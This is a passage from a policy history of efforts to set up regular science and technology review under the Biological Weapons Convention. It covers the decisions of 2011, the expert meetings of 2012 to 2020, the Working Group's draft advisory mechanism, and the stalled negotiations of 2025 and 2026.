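Governments scaled back their plans during the conference. They had apparently meant the working groups or continuing agenda items to supplement a different main topic each year, according to *The Seventh BWC Review Conference* (2011), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project. As the proposed meeting time fell, the continuing items became the main business. The Implementation Support Unit stayed at three posts, although it also had to run the sponsorship programme and a new database of offers and requests for assistance.

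The United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012) shows that the cost of even this programme nearly became a problem on the last afternoon. Spain's delegate noted that the estimated annual cost had risen from $721,700 in 2006 to about $1,387,000. Richard Lennane, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, replied that the programme had not grown and that the main cause was the dollar's fall from 1.21 Swiss francs to 0.9. That fall would raise costs in dollars by only about a third, so the delegates had some reason to be puzzled. Lennane also cited higher UN salaries, and said that governments could cut staff or shorten the meetings if they wanted to pay less.

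After a 35-minute break, the delegates accepted the budget with an added statement that it represented "zero real growth". Greece, which was under severe austerity, said it could not agree to any further rise in operating costs. Governments that argued this hard over the cost of an unchanged programme were unlikely to pay for an advisory board and its staff, although nobody at this meeting gave money as the reason for rejecting one.

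The consensus rule made every larger plan harder to agree on. Governments also failed to agree on letting the annual meetings take decisions, which some had proposed before the conference. Idriss Jazaïry, the Algerian ambassador who would chair the 2012 meetings, said that differences between North and South had hurt the negotiations. Even supporters of regular review wanted different versions of it, according to the survey, which may have made agreement harder still. An agenda item was probably the only arrangement that nobody had a strong reason to block.

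### How much came from the scientists' report

India influenced the decision more than the academies did. In support of its proposal, India cited Ban's message and the views of many governments, but not the academies' report. McLeish also thought that a consensus that something should be done was already forming before the conference. Scientists may have helped to build that consensus over several years, since the London workshop had called for more frequent reviews in 2006.

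The academies' report may have influenced the choice of yearly topics, which do not appear in India's paper. The first topic was enabling technologies, which the committee had identified as the area of fastest progress. The topics for 2013 and 2015 also cover much of the Beijing programme. But several governments had written about the same fields in their own submissions, so the overlap is weak evidence of the report's influence. A sentence in the Final Document about the growing convergence of biology and chemistry is similarly weak evidence.

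Conclusion 4 had little visible effect. The States Parties agreed on a list of subjects to discuss but did not say how they would use the results.

### Reactions

Van den IJssel thought the conference had "done pretty well" overall but could have done better in some areas. Pearson and Sims called the outcome modest. Avramchev, a former Macedonian ambassador, and Taleski, a colonel who headed a centre for preventive medicine, called the decisions disappointing. They counted science among the areas where the conference had made only minimal progress.

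They criticised the conference for not adopting a three-step process that had repeatedly received support at preparatory meetings. Working scientists would identify advances, government technical experts would assess them, and the States Parties would decide what to do. The conference also did not provide money for scientists to take part, give them a new way to contribute, arrange for work between meetings, or clearly decide whether somebody should lead work on the subject.

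Governments were more positive in their closing statements, which the United Nations recorded. The American delegate, Laura Kennedy, said that delegations had reason to be happy given the state of the world's finances, and mentioned the three standing items among the results. Japan was pleased that the Final Document reflected much of the substance of its working papers. Russia called the agreement a major achievement, and France was glad that governments had avoided a confrontation between blocs. But Mexico saw only a modest step forward, and Algeria regretted that ambitions had not matched the threat.

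Diplomats tend to praise agreements they have just negotiated, and most of these compliments were not about science. Still, Kennedy had a point about the circumstances, since governments had secured a place for science on the agenda every year while several of them were trying to cut costs. The critics were also right that the conference had provided almost nothing to make the yearly discussions useful.

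## What became of regular science review after 2011

From 2012 to 2015 the BWC's members discussed new science every year, as they had agreed at the Seventh Review Conference. Experts met in Geneva each summer and heard presentations on that year's topic and on recent advances in general. The Meeting of States Parties discussed the experts' report each December.

### The expert meetings of 2012 to 2020

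IAP, the network of academies that had helped convene the Beijing workshop, later listed the faults of such expert meetings. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, summarised the list. Governments had chosen the topics up to five years ahead and gave little guidance on how to approach them. Non-specialists took up too much of the discussion. It was hard to get invited scientists to say what their work meant for the treaty, and to bring what they said at side events into the formal proceedings. Governments that asked specific questions did not get answers.

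Gene editing illustrates the problem with fixing topics in advance. States chose the four annual topics in December 2011, some months before researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool. Gene editing fit most naturally under enabling technologies, but that was the topic for 2012, and the next three years covered other subjects. Governments could still raise gene editing under the general review of science, but they could not make it the topic for a year.

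The unanswered questions were a more serious fault, because better planning would not have fixed it. No person or body was responsible for working out what an advance meant for the treaty. In Beijing, the organisers had put researchers and policy experts into small groups after the talks to do this.

The academies returned to the subject in April 2016 with a round table on a possible advisory process. But the Eighth Review Conference that November could not agree on a programme of meetings for the following years. It passed the task to the 2017 Meeting of States Parties, which adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020. The programme included an annual Meeting of Experts devoted to science, known as MX2. Revill and colleagues thought the arrangements still left too little room for specialists to discuss the implications of new science in depth.

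The researchers also invited all 183 States Parties to answer a survey. Of the 42 that replied, 39 wanted a mechanism for systematic review. On who should take part, 23 preferred a limited membership and 12 preferred some form of open participation. The researchers acknowledged that these figures are only illustrative, and governments that liked the idea were probably more likely to reply.

The states that wanted a review mechanism had different reasons. Revill and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might need to agree on why they needed a review, whom it was for and how they would use the advice. The academies' committee had made much the same point ten years earlier, in Conclusion 4 of its report.

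### A mandate tied to other disputes

The Ninth Review Conference took up regular science review in late 2022. In CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Richard Guthrie recalls that delegates considered several proposals in some detail, but removed more and more of that detail during the last week in order to reach consensus. They decided to develop a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise States Parties, and left its design to a new Working Group.

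The Working Group is open to all States Parties and works by consensus. It had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. Science was one of seven subjects on its agenda. The others included compliance and verification, national laws, and help for countries that suffer a biological attack. The group also had to design a second mechanism, for international cooperation under Article X.

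Governments now treat the two mechanisms as a pair, and CBW Events judged that neither was likely to pass without the other. Delegations most concerned with security want science review to identify new threats, while those most concerned with development want it to help them benefit from new technology. These aims are compatible, but older disputes about Article X cause trouble. Some importing countries say that sanctions and refused export licences violate it, and exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what is safe to sell.

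The science mechanism is also tied to verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that the Working Group had put verification back on the agenda after 21 years of deadlock. Some delegations argue that only legally binding verification can be effective, while others want to explore voluntary measures as well. Because the group is negotiating one package, a government with a grievance about sanctions or verification can hold up the science mechanism even if it has little objection to the mechanism itself.

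Most early proposals for a science review mechanism called for either a small committee of selected members or a body open to experts from every willing country. In August 2023, the papers on such a mechanism that delegates cited most often came from Britain, Russia and Iran. Later proposals combined the two designs, with an open body that assigns some work to smaller panels. By August 2025, according to CBW Events, most delegations that stated a preference could accept this hybrid because it included what they wanted, even if it also included things they liked less.

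In 2024 supporters proposed holding a Special Conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms without waiting for the rest of the package, and the group's chair drafted a decision for it. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia presented an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters disagreed with. This stopped the plan, because a Special Conference would also have needed consensus. Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union, set out their own interpretation in a joint paper, but the conference never took place.

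### The mechanism in the chair's draft

The most complete public design is in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, submitted on 1 October 2025. It would create a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism with two permanent bodies and, when needed, temporary groups:

| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
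|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each State Party that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the year's topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, appointed by the Review Conference | Two meetings of three days a year | A report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed | Advice on one technical question |

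The Review Conference would first choose broad themes by consensus. Each December the Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics within a theme. The Review Group would meet within 90 days to make a first assessment. The Reporting Committee would then study the same topics, taking the Review Group's assessment into account, and write its report. Both documents would go to the next Meeting of States Parties, so governments would normally have advice about a year after asking for it. For each Review Conference the mechanism would also prepare a broad study of what new science meant for the treaty.

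If a question needed more specialised knowledge, the chair of the mechanism could propose a temporary working group. States Parties would approve it through a silence procedure, under which it would go ahead unless one of them objected by a deadline. The group would also need funding, some of which could come from voluntary contributions.

The draft combines the main options that the academies' committee described in 2011. The Reporting Committee resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, with fixed terms, geographical balance and a formal duty to report. The temporary groups could bring in specialists from universities and industry, as the looser arrangements would have. The Review Group has no close equivalent among the 2011 options. Its main purpose is to make the process inclusive, and it may reassure governments that fail to get an expert onto the Reporting Committee.

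Unlike the annual meetings of 2012 to 2015, the new committee could make recommendations. It would still have to adopt its reports by consensus, though they would include any minority views. One participant in the Harvard Sussex survey had suggested something similar, but with majority decisions. Recording dissent removes much of the incentive to block a report, but a determined member could still block one.

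The mechanism could only advise, so governments would keep control of policy. They would also have a good deal of influence over the advice, because they would nominate the experts and choose the themes, and any one government could stop a temporary group by objecting. Committee members would serve as individuals, disclose conflicts of interest and follow a code of conduct, but they could come from defence and military organisations as well as universities and companies. Both bodies would meet in private. These rules might protect experts who want to be independent, but they could not ensure that governments nominate such people.

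The ten paid days of expert meetings a year would be far more than the two or so that science could have expected under the 2011 programme. The draft would also enlarge the Implementation Support Unit, which had gained a temporary fourth post in 2022, to seven permanent staff. It is unclear how many of them would work on science, because one annex assigns the three new posts to the science mechanism, while another justifies what seem to be the same posts by the work of both mechanisms and several other new tasks. CBW Events reported estimates that the first phase of the whole package would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, whereas in 2011 governments had argued over a budget with no real growth.

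### The missed deadline

The Working Group began what was meant to be its final week on 8 December 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that failure to agree would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. Meyer began a paragraph-by-paragraph reading of a shortened draft. By the end of the second day, which included an evening session, delegates had reached page 8 of 29, and the first three pages were mostly facts and procedure.

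Two disputes from those days concerned science directly. Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical side belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the BWC. CBW Events warned that if chemical arms control experts applied the same logic, such developments could fall outside both treaties. Iran's view would also have narrowed science review in an area that the academies' committee had singled out in 2011.

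The other dispute was about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In 2022 the United States had argued for endorsing them, but now it said it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines.

The group did not finish. Delegates continued on days the annual Meeting of States Parties did not need and agreed to meet again in February, using a week from the session planned for August.

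### What still divided governments in 2026

In February 2026, delegations disagreed about who would control a science mechanism for the treaty, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes. By then, few questioned whether the treaty needed one.

Delegations were most divided over the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties. Some wanted it to oversee the mechanism and take decisions between Review Conferences. Others held that only a Review Conference may take decisions. Under that rule, the mechanism could stand idle for five years if a Review Conference failed to agree on the committee's members or themes. Supporters of a stronger annual meeting could cite 2017, when it agreed on a programme after the Eighth Review Conference had failed to do so. But the annual meeting is not reliable either. In 2023 and 2024 it could not hold substantive discussions,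 according to CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

Some delegations worried that a temporary group that only a Review Conference could create would come too late to deal with a sudden development. Delegates agreed that a group's meetings would have 60 days' notice, and that its members could shorten this period in urgent cases.

Delegations also differed over how closely experts should be tied to their governments. One question was whether the nominating country or the mechanism's chair should choose a successor when a committee member left. Many preferred the chair, because letting the country choose would make the expert look like a national representative. Others returned to the old distinction between factual reports and substantive reports with conclusions. CBW Events noted that delegates still had different ideas of how governments would use the reports,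 which made it hard to say what kind would be useful.

Diplomats' inexperience with scientific advice made matters worse. Several organisations had worked to teach them how it works before the 2022 conference, but three years later Guthrie thought that, after routine changes of posting, perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part. He also warned against writing very detailed rules for reports, since experts often know things that the people asking the questions do not.

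Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and said a gap might open between such abilities and governments' understanding of how to control them. When he first tried to confirm text that delegates had accepted informally, some withdrew their agreement in the formal meeting. Smaller groups, including one on science led by Pakistan, then made better progress. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to States Parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. This seems to give the open body a larger part in reporting than it had in the October draft. Delegates also agreed on language about temporary groups and on how to replace committee members.

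The United States alone opposed a compromise on geographical and gender balance in choosing experts. It had earlier wanted to remove any mention of either. Most other delegations that spoke supported Niger's proposal that the membership actually reflect fair geographical representation, not just aim for it.

By the end of the session, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5 percent of the words in the draft report, up from about 75 percent in February. That figure overstates their progress because Meyer had set aside the hardest subjects: the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and sanctions. Delegates found some common ground on sanctions later that week, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described controls on transfers as deeply contested. Acceptance was also provisional, so no government has to stand by any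 part of the report if the whole fails.

CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The American objections were also an obstacle, and several of them departed from earlier US policy.

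Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubted that many countries would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better for controlling biological weapons. Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use and, he thought, leaves room for some scientific advice. The protocol has no counterpart to Article X, so a science mechanism there would not have to wait for a cooperation mechanism. However, its advisers would mostly be limited to questions that help in investigating alleged attacks, a much narrower task than following biology as a whole.

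The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened on 7 December 2026, and UNODA scheduled it to run until 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message on the first day that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and technology. He said AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

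Even after a consensus report, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 would have to approve the plan for the mechanism, again by consensus. The annual meeting of 14–16 December is due to set the dates of that conference. Meyer has urged delegates to word the report so that the conference can put parts of it into effect at once. Otherwise the next opportunity might be the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032.
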